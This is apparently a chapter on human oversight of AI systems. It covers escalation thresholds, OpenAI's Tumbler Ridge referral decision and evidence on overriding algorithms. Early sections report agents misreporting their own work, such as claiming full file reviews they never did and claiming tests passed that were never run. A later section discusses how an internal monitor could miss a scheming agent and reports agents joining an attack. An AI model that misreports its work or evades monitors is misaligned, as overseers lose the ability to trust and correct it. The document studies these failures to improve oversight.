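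*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether agents disclose work they haven't done. The researchers asked agents running on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In just over half of those runs it claimed a full review anyway, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

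Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more open about the gaps. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary work. They could detect the silent omissions because they had a list of the files and a record of which ones the agent opened. An oversight team could attach such a record to every report, and software could produce it without a language model.

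### What reviewers catch

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked twelve people to judge whether an agent's answers were correct, using three kinds of summary. The participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text containing citations, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

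They also wanted to know what the agent had failed to find and which alternatives it had passed over. *Atlas* (2026), a tool for reviewing long research runs, shows these alternatives. In its user study, agents postponed an average of 22 options and ruled out 6 per run, and a list of completed actions would include none of them.

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the relevant places in the agent's log. Twelve new participants judged 77% of answers correctly with this interface and 73% with the ordinary log display, a difference that could easily be chance. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it. The checklist followed the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick for requirements the agent wrongly reported as met.

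The agents ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. In both studies, participants could open the full log, so the results don't show how people perform with only a summary.

### A limit that better reviewers cannot raise

Suppose the summaries at the software company omit the decisive detail in 5% of harmful cases, and reviewers catch 80% of the harmful cases whose summaries include it. Of 100 harmful cases, 95 have summaries with the detail, and reviewers catch 76 of them. If training raised their rate to 90%, they would catch about 86. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 95, because they never see the evidence in the other 5.

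At these rates, training the reviewers could still help more than improving the summaries, since perfect summaries would raise detection only from 76 to 80. If the summaries lost the detail in 30% of cases, the reviewers would catch 56. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 70, while perfect summaries with the existing reviewers would raise it to 80.

The company may not know which situation it is in. Planting harmful summaries in the reviewers' queue measures only the 80%. To measure the 5%, the company has to plant the harm in a transcript and let the software summarize it. If 10 of 200 such summaries lacked the detail, the true loss rate would plausibly be between 3% and 9%, at least for the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant.

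### Remedies and what they cost

Linking each statement to its source in the transcript takes little work and helps the overseer catch false statements. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest also marking any claimed result that no action in the log verified. In one of their cases, an agent reported that all tests passed although it had never run any. But links don't reveal what a summary omits, and the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests that they can make people more confident without making them much more accurate.

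Yang and colleagues automated this checking with a detector built on GPT-6 Astra, which compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Not every model is suitable. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge claims, it accepted 67% of a sample, while a human reader accepted only 36% of the same sample. Even a perfect detector of this kind would miss what the report leaves out, because it checks only the claims the report contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, calls the corresponding weakness "omission blindness".

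The overseer can also question a model that has access to the whole transcript. Asking "Did any personal data leave the company?" might have revealed the bank details. This takes a few minutes per case and lets the overseer decide what is relevant, but it only works if they think of the right question. How specific the question is also seems to matter. When Yang and colleagues simply asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. The detector used the same model and did much better, seemingly in part because its instructions drew on a list of known error types. If a question keeps proving useful, the company can add it to the template.

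Two independent summaries help if they fail in different cases. If each loses the decisive detail in 5% of harmful cases and the failures are unrelated, both lose it in only 0.25%. Reviewers who read both would then catch almost 80 of every 100 harmful cases instead of 76. If the second summary also fails in half of the cases where the first does, they would catch 78. Two copies of one model with the same template will probably omit many of the same details, so the company should vary the instructions as well as the model. The company also pays for twice as many summaries, and reviewers have more to read. If the extra reading lowered their own catch rate from 80% to 76%, it would cancel the gain. Showing them only the differences between the two summaries would reduce this risk.

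Reading a random share of transcripts in full takes the most reviewer time. If each transcript takes an hour, reading 4 of the day's 84 takes half a reviewer's day or more. About 8% of flagged sessions in the triage example were harmful, so the reviewer would find a harmful one whose summary omitted the decisive detail only about once in 60 days. Planted transcripts measure how often summaries lose such details with far less reviewer time. Full reading also exposes more private data, and Sumers and colleagues cite privacy as one reason not to have people read unflagged traffic.

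Reading transcripts can reveal problems that nobody thought to plant or ask about. Four a day may be enough if the reader has time to follow up anything odd and can get the template changed. The reader should open the transcript before the summary, since automation bias could otherwise lead them to look only for what the summary mentions.

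## Automating escalation: when a case must go to someone with more authority

An overseer who has read the summary and the transcript may still lack the knowledge or authority to close a case. In the earlier example, the overseer couldn't tell whether the contract covered the uploaded file, so they passed the case to the head of data security.

Escalation criteria are the rules for when a case must go to someone with more authority. Some apply to a kind of case, such as any transfer of customer data, and others to a level of risk, such as a credible threat of violence. The criteria also need to specify who receives the case, how soon that person must answer, and what happens if they don't.

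People sometimes escalate a case because it bothers them, even if it meets none of the criteria. Software escalates only the cases its criteria cover, so someone has to decide beforehand how much doubt is enough to escalate a case.

### The cost rule

A needless escalation (a false positive) wastes a senior person's time and sometimes does worse damage, while a missed one (a false negative) lets harm happen that the senior person could have prevented. Let C_fp and C_fn be the respective losses, and let p be the probability that the case is harmful.

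If the overseer escalates, the effort is wasted with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. If the overseer doesn't escalate, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when

p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

Suppose a needless escalation costs the company $100 of the security head's time and a missed leak costs $5,000, or 50 times as much. The threshold for escalating is then a leak probability of 100 / 5,100, or about 2%. An overseer who is 95% sure that the contract covers the file should still escalate, because not escalating has an expected cost of $250 and escalating has one of $95. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a miss costs ten times as much as a needless escalation, the threshold is about 9%, and if they cost the same, it is 50%.

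If overseers escalate every case with at least a 2% chance of being harmful, about 49 of every 50 cases that only just qualify will turn out to be harmless. A security head who doesn't expect this may conclude that the overseers are bad at their job, or start skimming the cases they send. The estimated harm of a needless escalation should therefore include the attention it takes away from the next case.

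The rule also depends on how much escalating helps. If the security head would prevent only half of the leaks, a missed escalation does half as much harm and the threshold rises to nearly 4%.

Software needs a real probability to apply the rule, and a risk score of 0.82 doesn't mean an 82% chance of harm. The company has to check what share of past cases with a given score turned out to be harmful. This takes many cases when the threshold is low. Among 500 cases with a true risk of 2%, about 10 would be harmful, but the count could easily be 6 or 14 by chance.

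After someone programs the threshold, the costs it is based on can change without anyone noticing. Suppose the contractor starts handling bank details, so that a leak now costs $50,000. The threshold should fall to 0.2%, but a check for drift would miss this because the agents' behavior and the monitor's accuracy haven't changed. Someone therefore has to review the costs periodically.

### The account OpenAI banned eight months before a shooting

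OpenAI faced a much harder escalation decision in June 2025. Over several days, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada, described scenarios of gun violence. An automated system detected the account and people then reviewed it, according to a letter to Canadian ministers from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

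The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to contact the police. Some saw the messages as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to do so, but the managers decided against it.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed two members of her family at home in the small town of Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. At least 25 other people were wounded.

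OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack. Once the attacker's name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for detecting banned users who return had missed her.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, because a user who poses a risk of imminent violence may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the banned account to the police if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence.

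In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

### What the software, the rule and the managers decided

The failure resulted from the actions of several people and systems rather than one decision by OpenAI, and each contribution needs a different remedy.

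| Who or what | Decision | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Flagged the account in June 2025 | OpenAI's statement |
| Reviewers | Assessed the account, and some employees wanted to tell the police | OpenAI's statement for the review, press reports for the disagreement |
| Referral rule | Required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI's statement to the press |
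| Senior managers | Decided against contacting the police | Press reports, and allegations in lawsuits |
| Software for detecting returning users | Did not catch the second account | OpenAI's statement |

The first flag was correct, so a more sensitive monitor would not have changed the decision in June. A better system for linking accounts might have given OpenAI a second chance to refer the user, depending on what she wrote in her other account.

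It is less clear whether the rule or the managers were at fault. The employees who wanted to tell the police may have thought the account met the threshold, in which case the managers read the same rule more strictly. Or they may have accepted that it fell short and wanted to refer it anyway, which would have been an override. New criteria are the right remedy if the rule was too strict, but if the managers misread a sound rule, loosening the criteria won't help much unless someone else also gets a say in applying them.

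The Province of British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. They allege that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, and that OpenAI's leaders declined. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court and stresses that every factual claim in the suit is untested.

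More evidence may come from the chat logs. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. However, readers will know about the shooting, which the reviewers did not when they assessed the conversations. A fairer test would mix the June conversations with similar ones from harmless users and ask people who don't recognise them to apply the old criteria.

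The requirement that a threat be "imminent" may be much of the reason the case wasn't referred. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so even a reviewer who knew it was coming could have answered that it wasn't imminent. The requirement makes sense if the company can keep watching the user and refer her later, when the danger is closer. But OpenAI was about to ban the account, and after that it would learn nothing more unless it recognised her when she came back.

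OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still gives "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" as the condition for notifying the police, but the evidence that can satisfy this condition has changed.

### A new rule and old cases

O'Leary wrote 16 days after the attack that OpenAI had worked on the new criteria "several months ago", so the company had probably begun loosening its rule before the attack. If the new criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI had a record of the account and a rule that would have sent it to the police, but nobody had applied the rule to that record. O'Leary doesn't mention OpenAI re-examining accounts it had banned under the old criteria.

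People who change any escalation rule can easily make the mistake of changing it only for future cases. Software then applies the new rule to cases that arrive later, while closed cases keep the verdicts they got under the old rule.

Rechecking only the disputed cases would be manageable, even if rechecking every closed case could be a huge task. An account that a dozen employees had argued about would have been near the top of a list of disputed cases. The company would need a record of which cases divided the reviewers, and software that stores only the final verdict doesn't keep one.

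A fully automated system applying the "credible and imminent" standard might well have reached the same verdict as the managers, and no employees would have been there to object. The employees' objections didn't change the outcome in June 2025, but they are the reason anyone outside OpenAI knows the case was close.

### Who pays for a missed case

OpenAI's old threshold seems hard to justify under the cost rule. If "credible and imminent" means that an attack is more likely than not, the threshold is 50%, which would be right only if a missed attack were no worse than a needless call to the police, and hardly anyone would accept that. The phrase could also mean a much lower probability, and the reviewers may not have agreed on one. Asking each reviewer to estimate the probability of an attack would have shown whether they disagreed about how likely it was or about how likely it had to be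 to justify calling the police.

A company may also set a high threshold because others suffer much of the harm when it fails to refer a case. Needless referrals take its employees' time and could drive users away, while the people of Tumbler Ridge suffered nearly all the harm from the missed referral. British Columbia has sued OpenAI and, according to Sharma, wants it to pay for policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school.

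The claim that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police rests on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case about a psychotherapist. No court has yet applied that duty to an AI company. On 7 December, OpenAI moved to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it has no such duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that by OpenAI's count ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

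OpenAI presents these figures as evidence that ChatGPT behaved responsibly, but they also suggest a criterion for escalation. Each refusal is a decision about a single message, while a count of refusals per user would show a human reviewer that the requests keep coming. Many harmless users may also accumulate refusals, for instance by testing the system's limits, so OpenAI would have to check how well the count separates them from harmful ones.

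### How much looser criteria catch, and whom

Suppose reviewers look for three signs in a flagged conversation: a target, a means and a time. Each sign appears in half of the real threats and in 5% of the harmless flagged cases, and the signs are independent of each other. (These figures are invented. OpenAI hasn't said that its old criteria required all three.)

A rule that requires all three signs catches 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the real threats. It wrongly refers 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%, of the harmless cases.

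A rule that requires at least two signs also catches the threats with exactly two. There are three ways to have exactly two signs, each with a probability of 12.5%, so the share of threats caught rises to 50%. Among harmless cases, the chance of exactly two signs is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.7125%, which brings the share referred to 0.725%. The looser rule catches four times as many threats and makes 58 times as many false referrals.

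Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare real threats are. The table assumes 40 of them among 100,000 harmless flagged cases.

| Rule | Real threats referred | Harmless cases referred |
|---|---|---|
| All three signs | 5 | About 13 |
| At least two signs | 20 | 725 |
| Difference | 15 | About 712 |

The looser rule makes about 47 extra false referrals for each extra threat it catches. If missing a threat is 50 times as bad as making a needless referral, the looser rule is barely worthwhile. If there were only 20 real threats among the same 100,000 harmless cases, it would make 95 extra false referrals for each extra threat caught, and the company should keep the strict rule. Nobody knows how many real threats there are, because some people who pose a threat never act and others are never identified.

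The signs are unlikely to be independent in practice. For example, someone planning a crime novel may ask about the weapon, the building and the date in one conversation. If 100 of the 100,000 harmless cases are like this, the strict rule makes about 112 false referrals instead of 13, and the looser one makes about 824. Loosening the rule then multiplies false referrals by about 7 instead of 58. The strict rule is therefore less precise than it looked, and loosening it sacrifices less precision.

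In its April post, OpenAI describes several steps between doing nothing and calling the police. Trained reviewers assess what the software flags and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a more detailed investigation with structured criteria, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with the difficult ones. OpenAI tells the police only about cases that pass this stage.

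Each step can have its own threshold, because a needless investigation does much less harm than a needless police visit. Suppose the two-sign rule sends its 745 cases to investigators, who correctly clear 90% of the harmless ones and pass on 90% of the real threats. The police would then receive 18 real threats and about 73 harmless cases. Under the strict rule they would receive only 5 real threats, and under the two-sign rule without investigators they would receive about ten times as many harmless cases. But investigators who see only the conversation may not reach 90% accuracy, especially when the user says it is for a story.

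### The privacy objection

In the example, the looser rule would report about 700 more harmless people to the police. These people wrote something dark to a chatbot, perhaps out of anger or for a short story, and may have thought it was private. A visit from armed officers can be frightening and occasionally dangerous, more so in some countries. Even the intermediate step does some harm, since employees read more private conversations.

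O'Leary gave privacy as a reason for caution, writing that most people use ChatGPT responsibly and that hundreds of millions of users need it to be private and secure. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reassuring them, but the concern is still reasonable.

Looser criteria could also catch fewer threats than the company expects. If users learn that ChatGPT reports people, some who are having violent thoughts will stop mentioning them, including some who might have accepted a suggestion to get help. Suppose each sign then appears in 40% of real threats instead of 50%. The two-sign rule would catch 35% of threats instead of half, which is still much more than the strict rule would catch.

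A referral to law enforcement can have serious consequences for the person reported. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

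OpenAI linked to a report of this case to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plans. The referral may have saved a child's life. But the man denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police had the same problem as an overseer with an incomplete summary, but the consequences were much more serious. A message can look very different depending on whether the user raised the subject or was answering a question.

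The pressure now is to refer more cases, unlike at US Bank and TD Bank, where false positives were the more visible errors. With threats of violence, the public hears about a missed case that ends in a massacre, while only the police and the person they visit may know about a needless referral. A company that adjusts its rule after each disaster is likely to keep lowering the threshold for referral, whether or not the last change went too far.

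An outside body could examine both kinds of error. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating and has ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Over 200 referrals, compared with what?

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year, or more than two a day. As Rijo points out, the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so there is no way to tell from this number whether the new criteria led to more referrals. OpenAI also didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them, or how many led to arrests or charges.

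An earlier figure would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because referrals can rise when the criteria are looser, more people use ChatGPT, or more of those people are dangerous. Telling these causes apart would require OpenAI to publish how many accounts its software flagged and how many of those its reviewers escalated.

The outcomes of referrals matter even more. At a threshold of 2%, 200 referrals might include as few as 4 real threats, while at a threshold of 50% they should include at least 100. The description "more than 200 referrals" would fit either case. The police often can't say whether someone would have gone through with a plan, so even good records would leave much uncertainty about how many threats were real. But the police could report how often they found a weapon or a specific victim, and how often they found nothing.

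OpenAI already publishes regular counts of other kinds of report. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments for user data. The company has promised a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo, it has not committed to including referrals by country.

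Referral counts also leave out missed cases. To find them, someone would have to recheck a sample of the accounts that reviewers dismissed or only banned, and search the company's records for the names of people later charged with violent crimes. OpenAI did such a search for Tumbler Ridge after the attacker's name became public. Doing these searches routinely would give the company its best evidence about the threshold, but it would also mean looking through the private accounts of people who may never have discussed violence with ChatGPT.

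### Escalating the behaviour of OpenAI's own agents

OpenAI also escalates cases about its own AI agents. There are two reasons to set a lower threshold for these cases: the sessions belong to employees at work, so escalation intrudes less on privacy, and the company can stop an agent without involving the police.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents it uses internally. A language model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, and assigns a severity level to anything suspicious. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and the more severe cases went to people within 30 minutes.

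IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of sessions in its first five months. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an AI system secretly works against the people in charge of it. About 1,000 sessions, or roughly seven a day, reached a moderate level and went to the company's safety oversight and security teams. Many of these came from employees testing the monitor.

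The absence of top-level cases is reassuring only if the monitor would recognise one. OpenAI's main evidence is that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others. But employees report only what they notice, and a scheming agent would try to avoid notice. The employees' deliberate tests are better evidence, provided that OpenAI counts how many the monitor missed and at which level it placed the rest. If the monitor rated a top-level test case as moderate, the case would still reach a person, but perhaps not one with enough authority to handle it.

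The cost rule also depends on how likely the behaviour is, which a severity level doesn't show. Suppose one agent has almost certainly deleted a temporary file, which would cost $50, and another has a 1% chance of having copied customer records, which would cost $50,000. The expected harm is about $50 in the first case and $500 in the second. A monitor that escalates only near-certain cases would escalate the file deletion and miss the possible copying of customer records. The company should therefore have the monitor report severity and probability as separate numbers, and set a lower probability threshold for more severe behaviour.

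The monitor checks sessions after the agent has acted, which limits what this kind of escalation can achieve. An upload takes seconds, so a review 30 minutes later can't prevent it, but the review can stop the agent from making further uploads and give the company time to change a leaked password. IT Brief Australia notes that a faster version of the monitor might eventually check actions beforehand.

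Starting a review quickly also doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The OpenAI incident described at the beginning would have met a 30-minute target for starting review, although the agent kept running for hours after the review began.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a security test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper does not examine OpenAI's own investigation, and it remains unclear whether the internal monitor covered these agents or when anyone was first alerted.

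To answer such questions about its own agents, a company needs a list of every place where they run, including test environments, and a record of four times for each escalated case: when the software flagged it, when a person opened it, when it reached someone with the authority to stop the agent, and when that person decided. The longest gap shows where to improve. If cases wait an hour for a manager to answer, a faster monitor will save little time, and the company would do better to let the first reviewer pause the agent while waiting. The company can test the whole route by planting a serious case on a Saturday night and timing how long the agent keeps running.

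## Letting people override the protocol in single cases

Instead of escalating a doubtful case, an overseer may override the protocol and decide the case alone.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave what is still the standard argument for letting people override a protocol in single cases. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. The formula may be excellent, but broken legs are too rare for it to include, and this one will keep the professor at home.

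A broken leg justifies an override because the formula leaves it out, nobody doubts it, and it changes the answer. Many facts that tempt people to override are weaker reasons. An overseer who stops a session because the agent contacted an outside server is probably reacting to something the monitor's score already includes. One who lets a session continue because the agent's code looks tidy may be relying on a sign that is just as common in harmful sessions.

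Mistaken overrides can easily do more damage than justified ones prevent, because a good protocol makes far more correct decisions than wrong ones. Suppose the protocol decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Even a skilled overseer, who corrects 50 of those errors, makes the results worse if they also mistakenly override 10% of the 900 correct decisions. That adds 90 new errors, for a total of 140 instead of 100.

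Let e be the share of cases the protocol gets wrong, h the share of those errors that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the overseer spoils. If all errors cost the same, overriding helps only when

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

In the example, f has to stay below about 5.6%. If the protocol improves until it gets only 10 cases wrong, and the overseer still corrects half of them, f has to stay below about 0.5%. Overseers therefore need to become more selective as the protocol gets better.

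### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. Turnover was a serious problem because the firms paid to train workers, and half of those who left had stayed 99 days or less. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. New hires then stayed about 25% longer, so the test evidently provided useful information about applicants.

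Recruiters could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception when a recruiter hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a green or yellow one. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A recruiter with a high rate might be biased or learn a lot from interviews. If recruiters made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

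Recruiters who made more exceptions ended up with worse hires. The data covered 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly 10 percentage points), the people they hired stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time.

Nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants who were passed over at first but hired from the same pool in a later month. They compared how long these applicants stayed with how long the lower-rated people hired before them did. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows, which could be chance. The gap was clearer when the recruiter had first chosen a red applicant, with passed-over yellows staying about 12% longer than the reds and passed-over greens about 14% longer.

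The main weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the recruiter then hired a yellow one, the data wrongly show an exception. The result held when they looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. Recruiters might also have preferred people who worked faster but left sooner. Output figures, available for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign of that. Still, the jobs were simple, and interviews may reveal more about people applying for complex ones.

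### Judges who overruled a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 such cases, decided by 62 judges in a large US city. Software scored how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or commit a new offence, and recommended release or detention. Judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

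The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the software would have done alone, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

These figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the overrides. This is hard to estimate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. A judge who releases fewer people will also usually see less misconduct, even if they choose badly, so the researchers separated skill from strictness by comparing each judge with the software at the same release rate.

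Suppose, for example, that a judge releases 83% of defendants, and the software would release the same share by freeing everyone who scored below a certain cut-off. The researchers need to know how much misconduct there would be if everyone below that cut-off went free. No judge frees all of them. But judges work rotating shifts, so each gets a practically random mix of defendants, and some release more than others.

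Suppose judges who release 80% of this group see misconduct among 14% of the people they free, and judges who release 90% see it among 15%. Extending a straight line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, the estimated misconduct rate for the software. If 18% of the people freed by the judge in question commit misconduct, that judge's overrides have added 2 percentage points to the rate.

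The estimate depends on how the line continues to 100%. Many judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to continue far, and other ways of drawing it gave similar results. The estimate depends much more on the random mix of defendants. Without using it, the researchers could only have said that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the software, depending on what one assumes about the people in jail.

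In this city, the law allows judges no aim other than preventing misconduct when they set bail, so other aims are unlikely to explain the results. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new offences or only violent ones.

The better judges overrode the software about as often as the others, in similar cases, and had similar experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the software ignored, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct.

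Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the software much better than they could tell which ones did. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the individual estimates were generally too imprecise to identify the best 10%, so it would be hard to let only those judges override.

### Screeners who noticed faulty scores

The best evidence for overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016, software began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from the family's records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the software labelled the case "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

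The software misread some records, partly because database searches returned zeros when they shouldn't have. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all cases labelled "mandatory", but only 57% of those where the label was wrong.

Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The visits supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

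De-Arteaga and colleagues think this was possible because the staff heard the call, could look up the correct information themselves in the county's records, and had done the job before the software existed. Newer staff, who have never worked without a score, might not do as well.

The staff caught only some of the errors and still investigated most of the cases wrongly labelled "mandatory". The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard, since some differ from the originals only because the information on a family changed after the call. Most importantly, the study shows that overrides can limit the damage from faulty software, but not that the staff would have beaten a correctly calculated score.

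This makes the Allegheny result compatible with the other two. Letting people override the software tends to make decisions slightly worse in ordinary times and better when the software fails. It helps more if people have a separate source of information. The bail judges usually made up their minds from the report that contained the score, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. But the recruiters had interviews and still did badly, so the separate source also has to be reliable.

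The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case where human judgement was useful. A reviewer caught and refused an AI agent's harmful contribution to a software project.

### Who benefits from extra information

The difference between better and weaker judges also appears in police work. In *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026) found that using information outside the standard questionnaire made higher-skill officers' predictions more accurate and lower-skill officers' predictions less accurate. Giving every overseer more material to read may therefore widen the gap between better and weaker overseers instead of improving everyone's decisions.

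Whole-system results can hide whether individual overrides helped. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a randomised trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and the analyses found no clear effect. Good and bad overrides may have cancelled each other out, or the tool may have added little to what the judges already knew.

The rate of agreement can also mislead. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) examined word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle. In a log, a caseworker who ignores a middling score but happens to reach the decision it suggested looks the same as one who followed it.

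### A power that Spanish police seldom used

In Spain, when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers fill in a form and software called VioGén assigns a risk level, which determines how the police must protect her. Officers can change the level, but they left it unchanged 95% of the time, which shows that people can have the power to override a system and rarely use it.

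Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes the 95% from a thesis published in 2014, so current practice may differ. The figure also shows only that officers raised the level in about one case in twenty, because they could not lower it. If an officer thought a level was too high, the case still counted as unchanged.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports the case of Lobna Hemid, who told police in Madrid in 2022 that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. An officer entered the answers to 35 questions, the software rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. Her husband later killed her. With hindsight, the officers should have raised the rating, but one death is not enough to judge how often officers would be right to do so.

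Spain replaced its rules on 30 June 2025 but kept this arrangement. *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), issued by the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the government department in charge of the police, allows officers to raise a level based on signs the form doesn't cover. This is close to a broken-leg rule. The clauses that grant this power don't mention a written reason, so paperwork may not be the main thing that deters officers from using it.

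But raising a level creates work. If an officer moves a case from low to medium, the police have to reassess it within 30 days instead of 60 or 90, and provide the protection that the higher level requires. According to Eticas, the makers of an earlier version set the boundaries between levels partly to match police resources. Officers who often raised levels would have needed more resources than the makers had planned for. Eticas also cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the software when the pandemic increased their workload, and complains that it is unclear who is responsible for the final level.

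### The pressure to follow a recommendation

Many organisations require a reason only when someone departs from the protocol. If harm results, an overseer who followed the protocol can point to it, while one who overrode it has to defend their own judgement.

Suppose an overseer expects four times as much blame for a wrong override as for wrongly following the protocol, and let r be the probability that the override is right. Overriding carries less expected blame only if

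r > 4 × (1 − r),

which means r has to exceed 80%. An overseer who is 70% sure that the protocol is wrong will follow it anyway.

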